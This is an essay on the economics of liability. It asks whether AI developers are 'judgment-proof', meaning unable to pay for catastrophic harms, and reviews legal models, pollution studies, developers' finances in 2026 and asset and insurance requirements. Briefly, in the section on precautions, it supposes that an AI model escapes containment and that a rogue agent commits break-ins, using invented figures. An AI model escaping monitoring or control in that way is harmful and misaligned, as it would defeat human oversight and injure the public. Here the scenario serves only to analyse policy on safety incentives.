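In Shavell's model, care is effort, such as paying attention while driving, that doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth. But testing an AI model costs money. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that when care costs money, a judgment-proof company has an extra reason to be careful. If an accident would take everything the company has, each dollar it spent on safety beforehand is a dollar the victims can't claim. The victims therefore bear part of the cost of care, and the company may even spend too much on it.

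*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) compares the two models. In Beard's version, the company has *y − x* left after paying for care, so it minimises *x + p(x)(y − x)*. It stops spending where *−p′(x)(y − x) = 1 − p(x)*. The left side is too small because the company's remaining assets are less than the harm, and this reduces care. The right side is also less than the full dollar that care really costs, and this increases care.

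For rare catastrophes, the second effect is tiny. The formula implies that a company overspends on care only if the assets it has left after paying for the right amount of care would cover more than *1 − p(x)* of the harm. That means more than 90% of the harm if the remaining chance of an accident is 10%, and more than 99.5% if the chance is 0.5%. In the $100 billion illustration, Beard's correction lowers the strict liability threshold from $40 billion to $39.8 billion and leaves the negligence threshold unchanged.

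Sensible owners might also not behave as Beard assumed. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that shareholders who expect an accident to bankrupt their company should pay themselves dividends rather than leave spare profits inside it. Each dollar spent on safety then costs them a full dollar in dividends, and Shavell's original result holds again. This argument fits a mature company with spare cash better than a fast-growing developer that needs all its money for chips and staff. Even for the growing developer, though, the discount on care is no larger than the chance of the accident.

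Economists disagree more about how Beard's point affects the choice of legal rule. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. Miceli and Segerson also allow for the cost of care but find that negligence produces the right amount of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. The findings differ partly because a strictly liable company in these models can take too much care.

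### Future profits and reputation

In Shavell's model, *y* is a fixed sum of money, but the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its bank balance. Van ’t Veld and colleagues therefore use the market value of the shares as the amount at stake. A developer with $10 billion in the bank and shares worth $50 billion would buy the safety programme even under strict liability, since 0.5% of $50 billion is $250 million. The victims might still collect far less than $50 billion, because a disaster could destroy the business that gave the shares their value.

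The prospect of losing future profits is a weaker deterrent if the owners can start again. Nothing in the model stops shareholders from saving their dividends and investing in an identical company after the first one fails. An AI developer's researchers could also move to a new company, taking much of their knowledge with them. A company already close to failure has few future profits to protect. And if a developer's profits depend on releasing an AI model before its competitors do, larger profits increase the reward for taking the risk as well as the loss if it goes wrong.

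Monopoly profits would give a company more to lose, so a few dominant developers might be safer than many struggling ones. But in the same model, market power never fully makes up for limited assets, because a company rich enough to take proper care must be charging customers too much.

Even a poor company has a reputation to lose. After a serious accident, customers may leave and governments may withdraw contracts, whether or not anyone sues. For the largest accidents, this threat adds little deterrence, because damages alone would wipe out the owners' stake in the company. Managers also risk their careers and sometimes their freedom, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets.

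### Four ways of being unable to pay

Companies become judgment-proof in different ways, and it matters which, because extra funding cures some of them and not others.

Some companies have few assets. A nightclub fire can do more harm than the owner could pay for, and a small AI company may build a dangerous model long before it has much money. A company can end up in this position without planning to, and it may already have raised all the money that investors will give it.

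Other companies have few assets by design. A corporate group can put its dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little, so that limited liability protects the rest of the group. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, tobacco and hazardous waste companies did this and said publicly why. Philip Morris, for example, said it created its holding company partly to insulate each business from the others' liabilities.

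Borrowing can have a similar effect. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with security over a company's assets collect before accident victims do. If the developer with $10 billion had borrowed $8 billion of it from such lenders, only $2 billion would be left for victims, and the safety programme would be worth $10 million to the shareholders instead of $50 million. The lenders would have little reason to insist on the programme, because they would expect to be repaid with or without it.

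The oil industry shows how readily companies can restructure to limit their liability. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. Van ’t Veld and colleagues quote press reports that shippers were preparing to divide their fleets into companies with one ship each. A Texas oil trader offered to take on ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, along with the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, but most of that period came before the Act, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase the Act caused.

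A company can also have plenty of money while it operates and none when the harm appears. Some products cause illness decades later, and by then the owners may have closed the company and taken out its assets. American state laws commonly let victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, up to the amount the shareholders received. A buyer that takes over the whole business may inherit its liabilities, but owners can often avoid this by selling the assets piece by piece. An AI developer that published a model's weights could likewise have closed years before someone used them in an attack.

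Finally, the harm may exceed what any company could pay. Hansmann and Kraakman wrote in 1991 that changes in technology and law had for the first time raised the prospect of claims larger than the net worth of even very large corporations. If a pandemic that began with help from an AI model caused $10 trillion of harm, a developer with $500 billion could pay for 5%.

A company is thinly capitalised, in the proper sense, when its owners could have provided more equity for the risks it was running, or left more in the business, and chose not to. The term can also fit a start-up that knowingly takes on a danger far greater than its funds, but a start-up that has raised all it can is mainly short of money. Dissolving a company is a different problem because it concerns when the owners take their money out, and the company may have had ample equity until then. A $10 trillion disaster would make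 every developer judgment-proof, however well its owners had funded it.

### Small firms in hazardous industries

If the theory is right, companies facing greater liability should arrange to hold fewer assets that a lawsuit could take. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern in industries where work could make people ill many years later. The delay gives a large company time to hand its most dangerous tasks to smaller firms, which will have little money when the workers sue.

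Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to study how many small firms entered different industries between 1967 and 1980, a period that includes the changes to American liability rules in the early 1970s. They measured an industry's danger by how often its workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. More small firms entered the more dangerous industries, which they attribute to large companies divesting hazardous work to escape liability.

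Hansmann and Kraakman cite Ringleb and Wiggins's study as finding that a very large proportion of small firms entering hazardous industries wanted mainly to avoid liability, but data on entry show only where small firms appeared, not why. They also point out that the study does not report how many of the firms were independent and how many were subsidiaries of larger companies. Other changes during the 1970s could also have affected dangerous industries differently from safe ones.

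Van 't Veld and colleagues offer another explanation, which does not require large companies to divest anything. Small firms that cannot pay for accidents have lower costs, so they can undercut larger competitors that can pay. In the simplest version of their model, only the smallest firms survive once the law imposes liability. The result reverses if large companies are much better at preventing accidents. At the same safety spending per unit of output, doubling a company's size would have to cut its accident rate per unit by at least half. Frontier AI might meet that condition, because a developer can test a model once and then supply it to millions of people. A 1992 follow-up study by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb used the same data and found more direct evidence that companies had given up stages of production, so both explanations may be partly right.

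A shift towards small firms would matter less if they were as careful as large ones. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, compared chemical spills across American states that had adopted strict liability for cleaning up toxic sites at different times. In states with strict liability, small firms appeared to cause a disproportionate number of the spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. For halogenated solvents, the liability rule made no detectable difference. The spill records seldom identified the company responsible, so Alberini and Austin inferred the role of small firms from state totals and the mix of manufacturers in each state. Their findings fit the theory, but they do not show that any particular firm spilled more because it could not pay.

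### Pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, provides a better test because it changed the extent to which parent companies were liable for their subsidiaries. Superfund, a federal law, makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites they owned or operated. The average cleanup costs $43 million, and some cost far more. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, which went bankrupt, and recovered only a fraction.

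If a subsidiary could not pay, the government could try to recover the money from its parent. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and some required only that it had the power to do so. Others generally required proof that the parent had abused the separation between the two companies. In 1998, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if it had abused that separation or had itself operated the polluting site.

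Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. About half of the plants in their data were in regions where the ruling gave parents more protection than before. The other plants, in regions that already had the narrower rule, served as the comparison group. The data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. By comparing plants that belonged to the same parent in different regions, Akey and Appel could rule out explanations that affected all of a parent's plants equally, such as a change of chief executive.

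In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5% to 9% more pollution into the ground, relative to the comparison group. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Superfund cleanups mainly deal with ground pollution, and releases into air and water did not change detectably. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, which makes it less likely that other regional changes explain the result.

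The plants polluted more because they did less to prevent it. They became 15% to 17% less likely to improve their production processes to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment, while their output and employment did not change measurably. These results match Shavell's prediction about care but not his prediction about activity. Akey and Appel argue that output did not change because pollution controls are often a fixed cost, so avoiding them does not make each extra unit cheaper to produce. Safety testing for an AI model is also largely a fixed cost, though whether to release a model is a bigger decision than how many units a factory should make.

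Two other results connect the change to inability to pay. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker credit scores, where a parent's protection from liability is most likely to matter. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel suggest that the ruling may have encouraged parents to keep little capital in their subsidiaries, although larger cleanup bills could also have weakened the subsidiaries' finances. They found no statistically significant increase in the number of subsidiaries that went out of business.

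The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The plants reported their own emissions and faced penalties for false reports but not for high ones. Nearly 85% of the observations show no ground pollution, and to include those zeros, Akey and Appel added one to each figure before taking its logarithm. *Count (and count-like) data in finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that estimates from this common method have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign.

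Some of Akey and Appel's other tests are less exposed to that criticism. Among plants with publicly traded parents, the probability of releasing any ground pollution of a given chemical rose by about 3 percentage points, a result that does not depend on the logarithm. Across all subsidiaries, the rise was only about 0.8 points and was not statistically significant once they allowed for trends in each industry. The main finding also held when they left out each region in turn and when they looked only at plants that were already polluting the ground in 1997.

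The study covers familiar kinds of pollution from factories that environmental regulators also supervised, so its figure of 5% to 9% is a poor guide to how much less careful a judgment-proof AI developer would be. The study does show that established companies, including large public ones, did less to prevent pollution when the law reduced how much they could lose through a subsidiary.

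## Could frontier developers pay for a catastrophe?

Frontier developers range from start-ups to some of the most profitable companies in the world, so whether they are judgment-proof depends on the company as well as the size of the harm. In 2025, Trout asked which of them could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. That is about the most that any company can insure commercially, and Trout did not mean it as a forecast of what an AI accident would cost.

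### Trout's $20 billion test

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid the bill, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout expected the same bill to bankrupt smaller firms such as Imbue, Mistral and Cohere. Their revenue was at most about $100 million a year, and their main assets were software, a brand and their staff's knowledge. Such assets lose much of their value when a company fails. California also voids non-compete clauses, so researchers there can leave for a rival.

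Trout was less sure about the companies in between. Anthropic might survive by persuading investors to put in more money. OpenAI had the same option, but its backers might instead rush to sell their shares. Elon Musk's xAI looked safer because Musk was extremely rich and the company controlled Colossus, a supercomputer with chips worth roughly $4 billion. But Musk's wealth is weak evidence that xAI could pay, because limited liability would have allowed him to let the company fail.

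### The same test at the end of 2026

These companies' finances have changed greatly since then. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic's cash and the lower figure for its computing commitments come from its prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The higher figure for commitments and the third-quarter revenue come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic (2026) reported the proceeds of its share sales. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from the press. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its valuation, and *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital,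 2026) gives its computing commitments. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives both companies' losses.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $122 billion, plus $117.6 billion before fees from share sales in November | Not public; the company announced $122 billion of new funding in March, some of it payable later |
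| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
| Quarterly operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Computing commitments | $630 billion to $800 billion | $750 billion |

Anthropic could now pay $20 billion in cash about twelve times over. The $80.7 billion net loss that its prospectus shows for the first half of 2026 is a poor measure of its ability to pay. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. The business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent on operations.

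OpenAI could probably pay $20 billion too, but with more difficulty. It is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A $20 billion liability would equal about five months of its 2026 cash use, and OpenAI would soon have to replace the money.

xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion on the stock market in June 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Victims could reach that money if a court held SpaceX itself liable.

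### Why a valuation is not money in the bank

Anthropic's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The shares belong to investors, and victims have no claim on them. The investors still have a reason to be careful, because they could lose the value of their shares.

A company can also turn a high valuation into cash by selling new shares. In November, Anthropic raised its $117.6 billion by selling about 8% of itself. After an accident, the terms would depend on what investors thought the business was still worth. Suppose the company needs to raise *L* to pay damages, and the business will be worth *V* after paying them. Because the new investors' money goes to the victims, the investors will want at least a fraction *L/V* of the shares.

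If *L* is $100 billion and the business is still worth $1.5 trillion, the new investors need just under 7% of the shares. If the accident has cut the value of the business to $150 billion, they need two-thirds. If the business is worth less than $100 billion, the company cannot raise the money, because even the whole company would be worth less than the investment.

An accident that caused enormous harm would probably also reduce *V* sharply. Customers might leave, and governments might order the company to withdraw its models. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use. Much of its revenue comes with no long-term commitment, while its computing contracts run for years, so its revenue could fall much faster than its bills.

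The companies most likely to rescue a developer might be in trouble at the same time. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in November, and an accident that turned the public against AI would hurt them too. Even without an accident, a high valuation does not guarantee that a developer can raise unlimited funds. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target to $20 billion, less than 2% of its valuation.

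### BP and PG&E

The oil company BP and the California utility PG&E both faced liabilities larger than $20 billion. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's shares lost more than half their value in about two months, and the company eventually put the total cost at about $65 billion before tax.

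BP paid for its oil spill. It had about $100 billion of equity beforehand, and its other oil fields kept producing income. It suspended its dividend, sold about $38 billion of assets and set up a $20 billion fund for claims. Most businesses and individuals claimed through a settlement with no overall limit, which cost much more than the $7.8 billion BP first expected. Federal, state and local governments agreed to accept $20.8 billion in instalments over up to 18 years.

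The utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting claims of more than $30 billion from wildfires in California. Its equipment had started several of the state's fires in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Californian law can make utilities pay for such fires even if they were not negligent. PG&E's shares were worth about $36 billion before the fires of October 2017 and about $4 billion by the time of the filing.

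PG&E settled the claims for $25.5 billion. Insurers and investors who had bought insurers' claims received $11 billion, and public bodies received $1 billion. The remaining $13.5 billion went into a trust for people who had lost relatives, homes and businesses in the fires PG&E caused. Half of it was in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation depended partly on the company's share price. PG&E's existing shareholders also kept part of the company. The trust has paid roughly 70% of the value of the claims it approved, and many victims waited years.

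Both companies could pay as much as they did because they stayed in business. Refiners still wanted BP's oil, and Californian households could not switch to another electricity grid. A developer's customers can move to a rival's model much more easily. Alphabet most resembles BP, since it would still have its advertising income if it had to shut down its most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable source of income.

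### What victims could seize

Frontier developers don't own much of what they use. Franzen reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but Tully found only $482 million of capital spending, which is spending on equipment and buildings the company owns. Anthropic rents most of its computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. The rented capacity includes some at Colossus, which Trout had counted as an asset of xAI. Because Anthropic doesn't own these machines, people harmed by one of its models could not have them sold to pay damages.

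Other equipment belongs to companies that exist only to own it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one that bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which is guaranteed by Broadcom, a chipmaker. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the leasing company's lenders would be repaid from the chips before anyone else. Arrangements like this help developers raise money cheaply, but they leave less for victims to collect. Nothing suggests that Anthropic designed this one to escape liability. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun buying some chips itself, which would give victims more to claim unless it borrows against those chips.

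Cash is the easiest asset for victims to collect, but Anthropic raised its cash to spend it. Its prospectus lists $630 billion of computing contracts, of which about 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Anthropic also warns that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. One large court award could therefore lead many other creditors to demand payment at once.

Those creditors would share the money with the victims. Suppose a developer with $240 billion goes bankrupt owing victims $300 billion. With no other creditors, the victims would recover 80% of their losses. If its computing suppliers also proved $200 billion in unsecured claims for broken contracts, everyone would recover 48%, and the victims would get $144 billion instead of $240 billion. If the suppliers' claims were secured by the developer's assets, the suppliers would be paid first and the victims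 would get $40 billion.

That leaves the model weights, which may be the company's most valuable asset. A bankruptcy court could sell them, but a model loses value quickly as rivals release better ones, and a buyer would need expensive computing power to run it. If the model had caused the disaster, few companies might want it, and a government might forbid the sale. Selling dangerous weights to the highest bidder could also lead to a second accident.

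### From $1.5 billion to $1 trillion

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), its insurance did not cover the whole amount. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, so it could pay the rest itself. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $75 billion in total. Such an award was unlikely, but Anthropic could not have paid it at the time.

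The table shows who could probably pay larger sums today, assuming the liable company is the one with the money and not a subsidiary.

| Harm | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Small start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few, with new investment |
| $20 billion | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| $100 billion | Yes, though painfully | Yes, but it might then default on its computing contracts | Only with new investors | No |
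| $1 trillion | Perhaps the most profitable, over many years | No | No | No |

A $100 billion liability would hurt even the largest companies. At the end of 2025, their shareholders' equity ranged from roughly $200 billion at Meta to roughly $400 billion at Alphabet and Amazon. They could all pay by selling assets, borrowing or using profits. Anthropic has enough cash, but paying would use more than 40% of it when its customers might already be leaving.

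To pay $1 trillion in damages, Anthropic would have to raise about $760 billion on top of its cash. Investors would have to believe that the business was still worth more than $760 billion after one of the worst accidents in history. They would also have to put in more than six times what they did at Anthropic's stock market listing in November, which was the largest ever.

Alphabet has a better chance of paying. If its creditors accepted instalments over 18 years, as governments did with BP, $1 trillion would cost it about $56 billion a year, compared with its 2025 profit of about $130 billion. But it is spending much of its income on data centres, and victims with urgent needs may not agree to wait 18 years.

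### Small developers, open weights and foreign firms

A much smaller accident is enough to make a small developer judgment-proof. This would matter less if only rich companies could build dangerous models, but reaching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. A start-up may be able to build a model that only the leading companies could have built two years earlier.

Developers that publish their models' weights range from Meta to university groups with almost no money. They earn little or nothing from most later uses of a model, so their assets may not grow as more people run it and the risk of harm increases. They also cannot recall the weights after discovering a danger. Someone who modifies an open model and causes a disaster will probably have even less money than the original developer.

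Foreign developers may have enough money and still not pay. An American court must have jurisdiction over the company, and a victim who wins must then find assets in the United States or ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have seldom enforced American judgments. A company that can avoid paying in this way has incentives similar to those of a company that is judgment-proof in the usual sense, meaning that it lacks the money to pay.

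American courts have some leverage over companies that want American customers. After defective drywall from China damaged thousands of American homes, one state-controlled manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, refused to pay a judgment against it. In 2014, a federal judge barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $248 million. A similar ban would have less effect on a developer that gives its model weights away and sells little in America.

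### Whether more capital would change behaviour

Trout concludes that other forces, especially competition between developers, distort leading developers' safety decisions more than judgment-proofness does. This surprised Trout, whose earlier work, like Weil's, had presented judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem. One reason is that $20 billion of insurance is small compared with what these companies already have. Trout also doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, would act much differently if each had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

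Trout's intuition about Altman and Musk is plausible, but Shavell's model predicts much the same thing once *y* includes the value of the shares. A reserve makes a company more careful only if it increases what the owners stand to lose. The owners of a company worth $1.25 trillion already have far more than $80 billion at stake, so moving some of it into a reserve adds little to their potential loss. The thought experiment is therefore a reason to think that these companies are not judgment-proof for moderate accidents. Judgment-proofness may still matter for an accident that costs $10 trillion, of which the owners would lose at most an eighth.

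Guesses about how two famous people would react are also weaker evidence than data on how companies have behaved. Akey and Appel found that factories spent less on preventing pollution when their parent companies had less to lose. But those factories were not racing to develop a new technology, and a founder who cares more about winning than about money might respond less to liability.

Weil thinks most of the expected harm from advanced AI comes from accidents so large that no developer could pay for them. If so, the leading companies' new wealth solves only a small part of the problem.

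Whether Weil is right depends on how quickly accidents become less likely as they become larger. If an accident ten times as costly is one-tenth as likely, accidents of each size contribute equally to expected harm. If it is more likely than that, the largest accidents contribute the most. For example, a 1% chance of $20 billion in harm has an expected cost of $200 million, while a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion has an expected cost of $10 billion. OpenAI's owners could lose no more than $1.25 trillion in the larger disaster, so they would have reason to treat its expected cost as $1.25 billion.

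Nobody has the accident records to estimate these probabilities well. Anthropic treats the largest accidents as a real possibility. In its prospectus, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company says that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No amount of capital would make liability work in the case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

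Trout's and Weil's positions are more compatible than they seem, because Trout's test only goes up to $20 billion. The richest developers can pay that much, so a lack of money can't explain why they would take too little care over accidents of that size. Extra capital could matter more for accidents costing between about $100 billion and $1 trillion, which some leading developers could pay for and others could not. It could also matter at much lower sums for small developers, and Trout agrees that insurance would make them less judgment-proof.

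## Requiring capital or insurance in advance

A government could require developers to prove, before they do anything dangerous, that they could pay for an accident. Lawyers call this a financial responsibility requirement, and drivers, builders, banks and companies that transport hazardous waste already face one. A company can usually meet it with its own assets, liability insurance or a mixture of the two. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares these options and finds that the choice between them depends largely on whether an insurer can observe how careful a company is.

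### Keeping out companies with too little at stake

The simplest rule bars any company whose assets fall below a set minimum. In the $100 billion illustration, the developer with $10 billion skips the $200 million safety programme and releases its model for any gain above $100 million, although the release costs other people $1 billion on average. A minimum of $20 billion would prevent this developer's releases worth between $100 million and $1 billion, which do more harm than good. But it would also prevent a release worth $3 billion, even though that release would leave society $2 billion better off even without the safety programme.

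Because of these lost projects, Shavell finds that the best minimum is lower than the full harm. Suppose the government lowers the minimum from $100 billion to $99 billion. A developer with $99 billion buys the programme and then has a 0.5% chance of losing everything, so it expects to pay $695 million in all, $5 million less than the release costs society. The developer may make a few releases that are worth slightly less than they cost society, but none makes society worse off by more than $5 million. It can also make releases worth billions, which the higher minimum would have prevented.

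How far the minimum should fall depends on how many developers with modest means have valuable projects, and a regulator would struggle to find that out. The test for having any minimum at all is simpler. In Shavell's model, a minimum is worth having if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm when people take no care.

Shavell's minimum asset requirement limits who may take part but makes nobody more careful, because he assumes each participant's assets are fixed, whereas real companies can raise money. If the developer with $10 billion sold $35 billion of new shares to meet a $45 billion minimum, it would have enough at stake to buy the programme. Shavell notes that the ability to raise money favours a higher minimum, since the rule then shuts out fewer worthwhile projects. The money also has to stay in the company, because a developer could otherwise show a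 regulator a large balance in January and spend it on computing by December.

### Turning possible ruin into a premium

Most laws of this kind let a company count insurance towards the required sum. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000, because a court can take no more than $100,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, payable whether or not an accident happens. Someone who expects to gain $3,000 from the activity would go ahead without insurance, but not if they had to pay that premium.

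Insurance also lets in people whom an asset rule would exclude. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident causes a loss of 100 and has a 10% chance of happening whatever anyone does. Most people would gain 5 from the activity and the rest would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. An asset minimum of 50 deters the first group but also shuts out anyone in the second group who has less than 50. Compulsory cover for the full 100 costs at most 10, deters the first group equally well, and lets in everyone in the second group who has at least 10.

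Some people still cannot afford the premium for an activity that is worth its risk. A poor driver may value a car highly but be unable to turn that value into cash. Companies are less likely to have this problem because their gains are in money, and they may be able to borrow against them. Shavell therefore concludes that full compulsory insurance is desirable for companies that endanger strangers, provided that insurers can observe how much care the companies take.

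### Why it matters what the insurer can see

An insurer that can observe precautions charges less to a company that takes them. Shavell's person with $100,000 gains only $100 from cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover, the same precaution also cuts the premium by $500. More generally, a company whose assets and cover must total *z* chooses its care to minimise *x + p(x)z*, as it would if it owned *z* itself.

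The table applies this to the developer with $10 billion under strict liability. It assumes that premiums are fair and, in rows where the insurer cannot see the programme, that they are based on a 1% risk.

| Compulsory cover | Can the insurer see the programme? | Cut in premium from buying it | Cut in the developer's own expected loss | Total saving | Does it pay $200 million for the programme? |
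|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $20 billion | Yes | $100 million | $49 million | $149 million | No |
| $20 billion | No | None | $49 million | $49 million | No |
| $90 billion | Yes | $450 million | $43 million | $493 million | Yes |
| $90 billion | No | None | $46 million | $46 million | No |

Full cover solves the problem if the insurer can observe the programme. Cover of $20 billion is too little, because the programme would then save the developer only about $150 million and costs $200 million. The developer would need roughly $30 billion of cover for the programme to pay for itself, but Trout estimates that the most any company can insure commercially is about $20 billion.

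The smaller policy still does some good, because it raises the developer's expected bill without the programme from $100 million to about $300 million. The developer therefore gives up releases worth less than that. Under a negligence rule, $20 billion of cover would also be enough to make the developer more careful, if a court would treat the programme as required care. The programme would then save about $300 million, because neither the insurer nor the developer would owe anything after an accident.

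When an insurer cannot observe a company's precautions, insurance can make the company less careful than it would be without insurance. The familiar reason is moral hazard. Shavell describes someone with $200,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. An accident would cost this person $100,000 without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover. If the harm were $1 million, an accident would take everything the person has, with or without a $500,000 policy. Insurance would still weaken care, because paying a premium of, say, $30,000 leaves the person only $170,000 to lose.

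In the table, that second effect reduces the value of the programme by only a few million dollars. Ordinary moral hazard could matter more for a developer that faces accidents of many sizes. An uninsured developer with $10 billion has a strong incentive to avoid an accident that costs $5 billion. If it must carry $20 billion of cover from the first dollar of loss, and its insurer cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, that incentive largely disappears. A law meant to prevent catastrophes could therefore increase the number of moderate accidents. A policy that covers only losses above what the developer can afford would avoid much of this problem.

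Shavell shows that a minimum asset requirement can work better than an insurance requirement in such conditions. Suppose an accident costs 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 cuts its chance from 15% to 10%. Someone with assets of 50 takes the precaution because it reduces their expected liability by 2.50, while someone with assets of 20 does not because it reduces theirs by only 1. Requiring assets of at least 50 therefore admits only people who take the precaution. A low insurance requirement would also admit people who do not take it. An insurance requirement high enough to deter them would force people with assets of 50 to buy insurance. Paying the premium would leave those people with less to lose in an accident, so they would stop taking the precaution.

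### Precautions that limit the damage

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely but not less severe. Some AI precautions mainly reduce severity. For example, monitoring that stops a rogue agent within minutes does little to prevent its first break-in but could prevent many later ones. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (2019) adapts the model to such precautions and reaches a harsher conclusion about companies with few assets.

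To see why, suppose (with invented figures) that a model has a 1% chance of escaping whatever the developer does. An escape causes $100 billion of harm, or $10 billion if the developer has spent $200 million on a containment system. A developer with $25 billion could pay for the smaller accident, but it still has no financial reason to buy the system. With the system, it expects to pay $300 million, which is the $200 million plus 1% of $10 billion. Without it, the developer expects to pay only $250 million, which is 1% of everything it has. In general, a company takes care only if its assets are at least *h(x\*) + x\*/p*, where *h(x\*)* is the harm that remains after proper care, *x\** is the cost of that care and *p* is the chance of an accident. In this example, the threshold is $30 billion. Companies below the threshold take no care, whereas in Shavell's model care declines gradually as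 assets fall.

Lowering the minimum slightly is therefore no longer harmless. A developer with $29 billion would impose $1 billion of expected harm, the same as a developer with nothing. If the average release by developers just below the minimum is worth less than $1 billion, the best rule excludes every developer with less than $30 billion. Kim and Koh describe this as a complete ban on judgment-proof participants, though wealthier companies can continue the activity. The minimum is also three times the $10 billion of harm that a careful developer would cause, so a regulator who looked only at accidents caused by careful developers would set it too low.

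Kim and Koh also find that the requirement should be at least as high when insurance counts towards it as when it does not, and often higher. However, their model assumes generous insurance. After an accident, the insurer pays out the whole cover and the insured keeps whatever the victims do not need, which preserves the reward for limiting the damage. An ordinary liability policy pays only what the insured owes, so a developer with one would gain less from containment unless its insurer could see the system and lower the premium accordingly.

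### Bonds for Texas oil and gas drillers

Oil and gas wells fit the theory quite closely. An unplugged well can contaminate groundwater, and a small operator can go bankrupt and leave the state with an "orphan" well. In June 2001, Texas passed a law that made every operator post a bond or meet an equivalent requirement. Blanket bonds ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells the operator had. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of cover depended on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

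In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to measure the effects. Each company became subject to the requirement when it renewed its annual licence during the year starting in March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare companies already subject to the rule with similar companies that were not yet subject to it.

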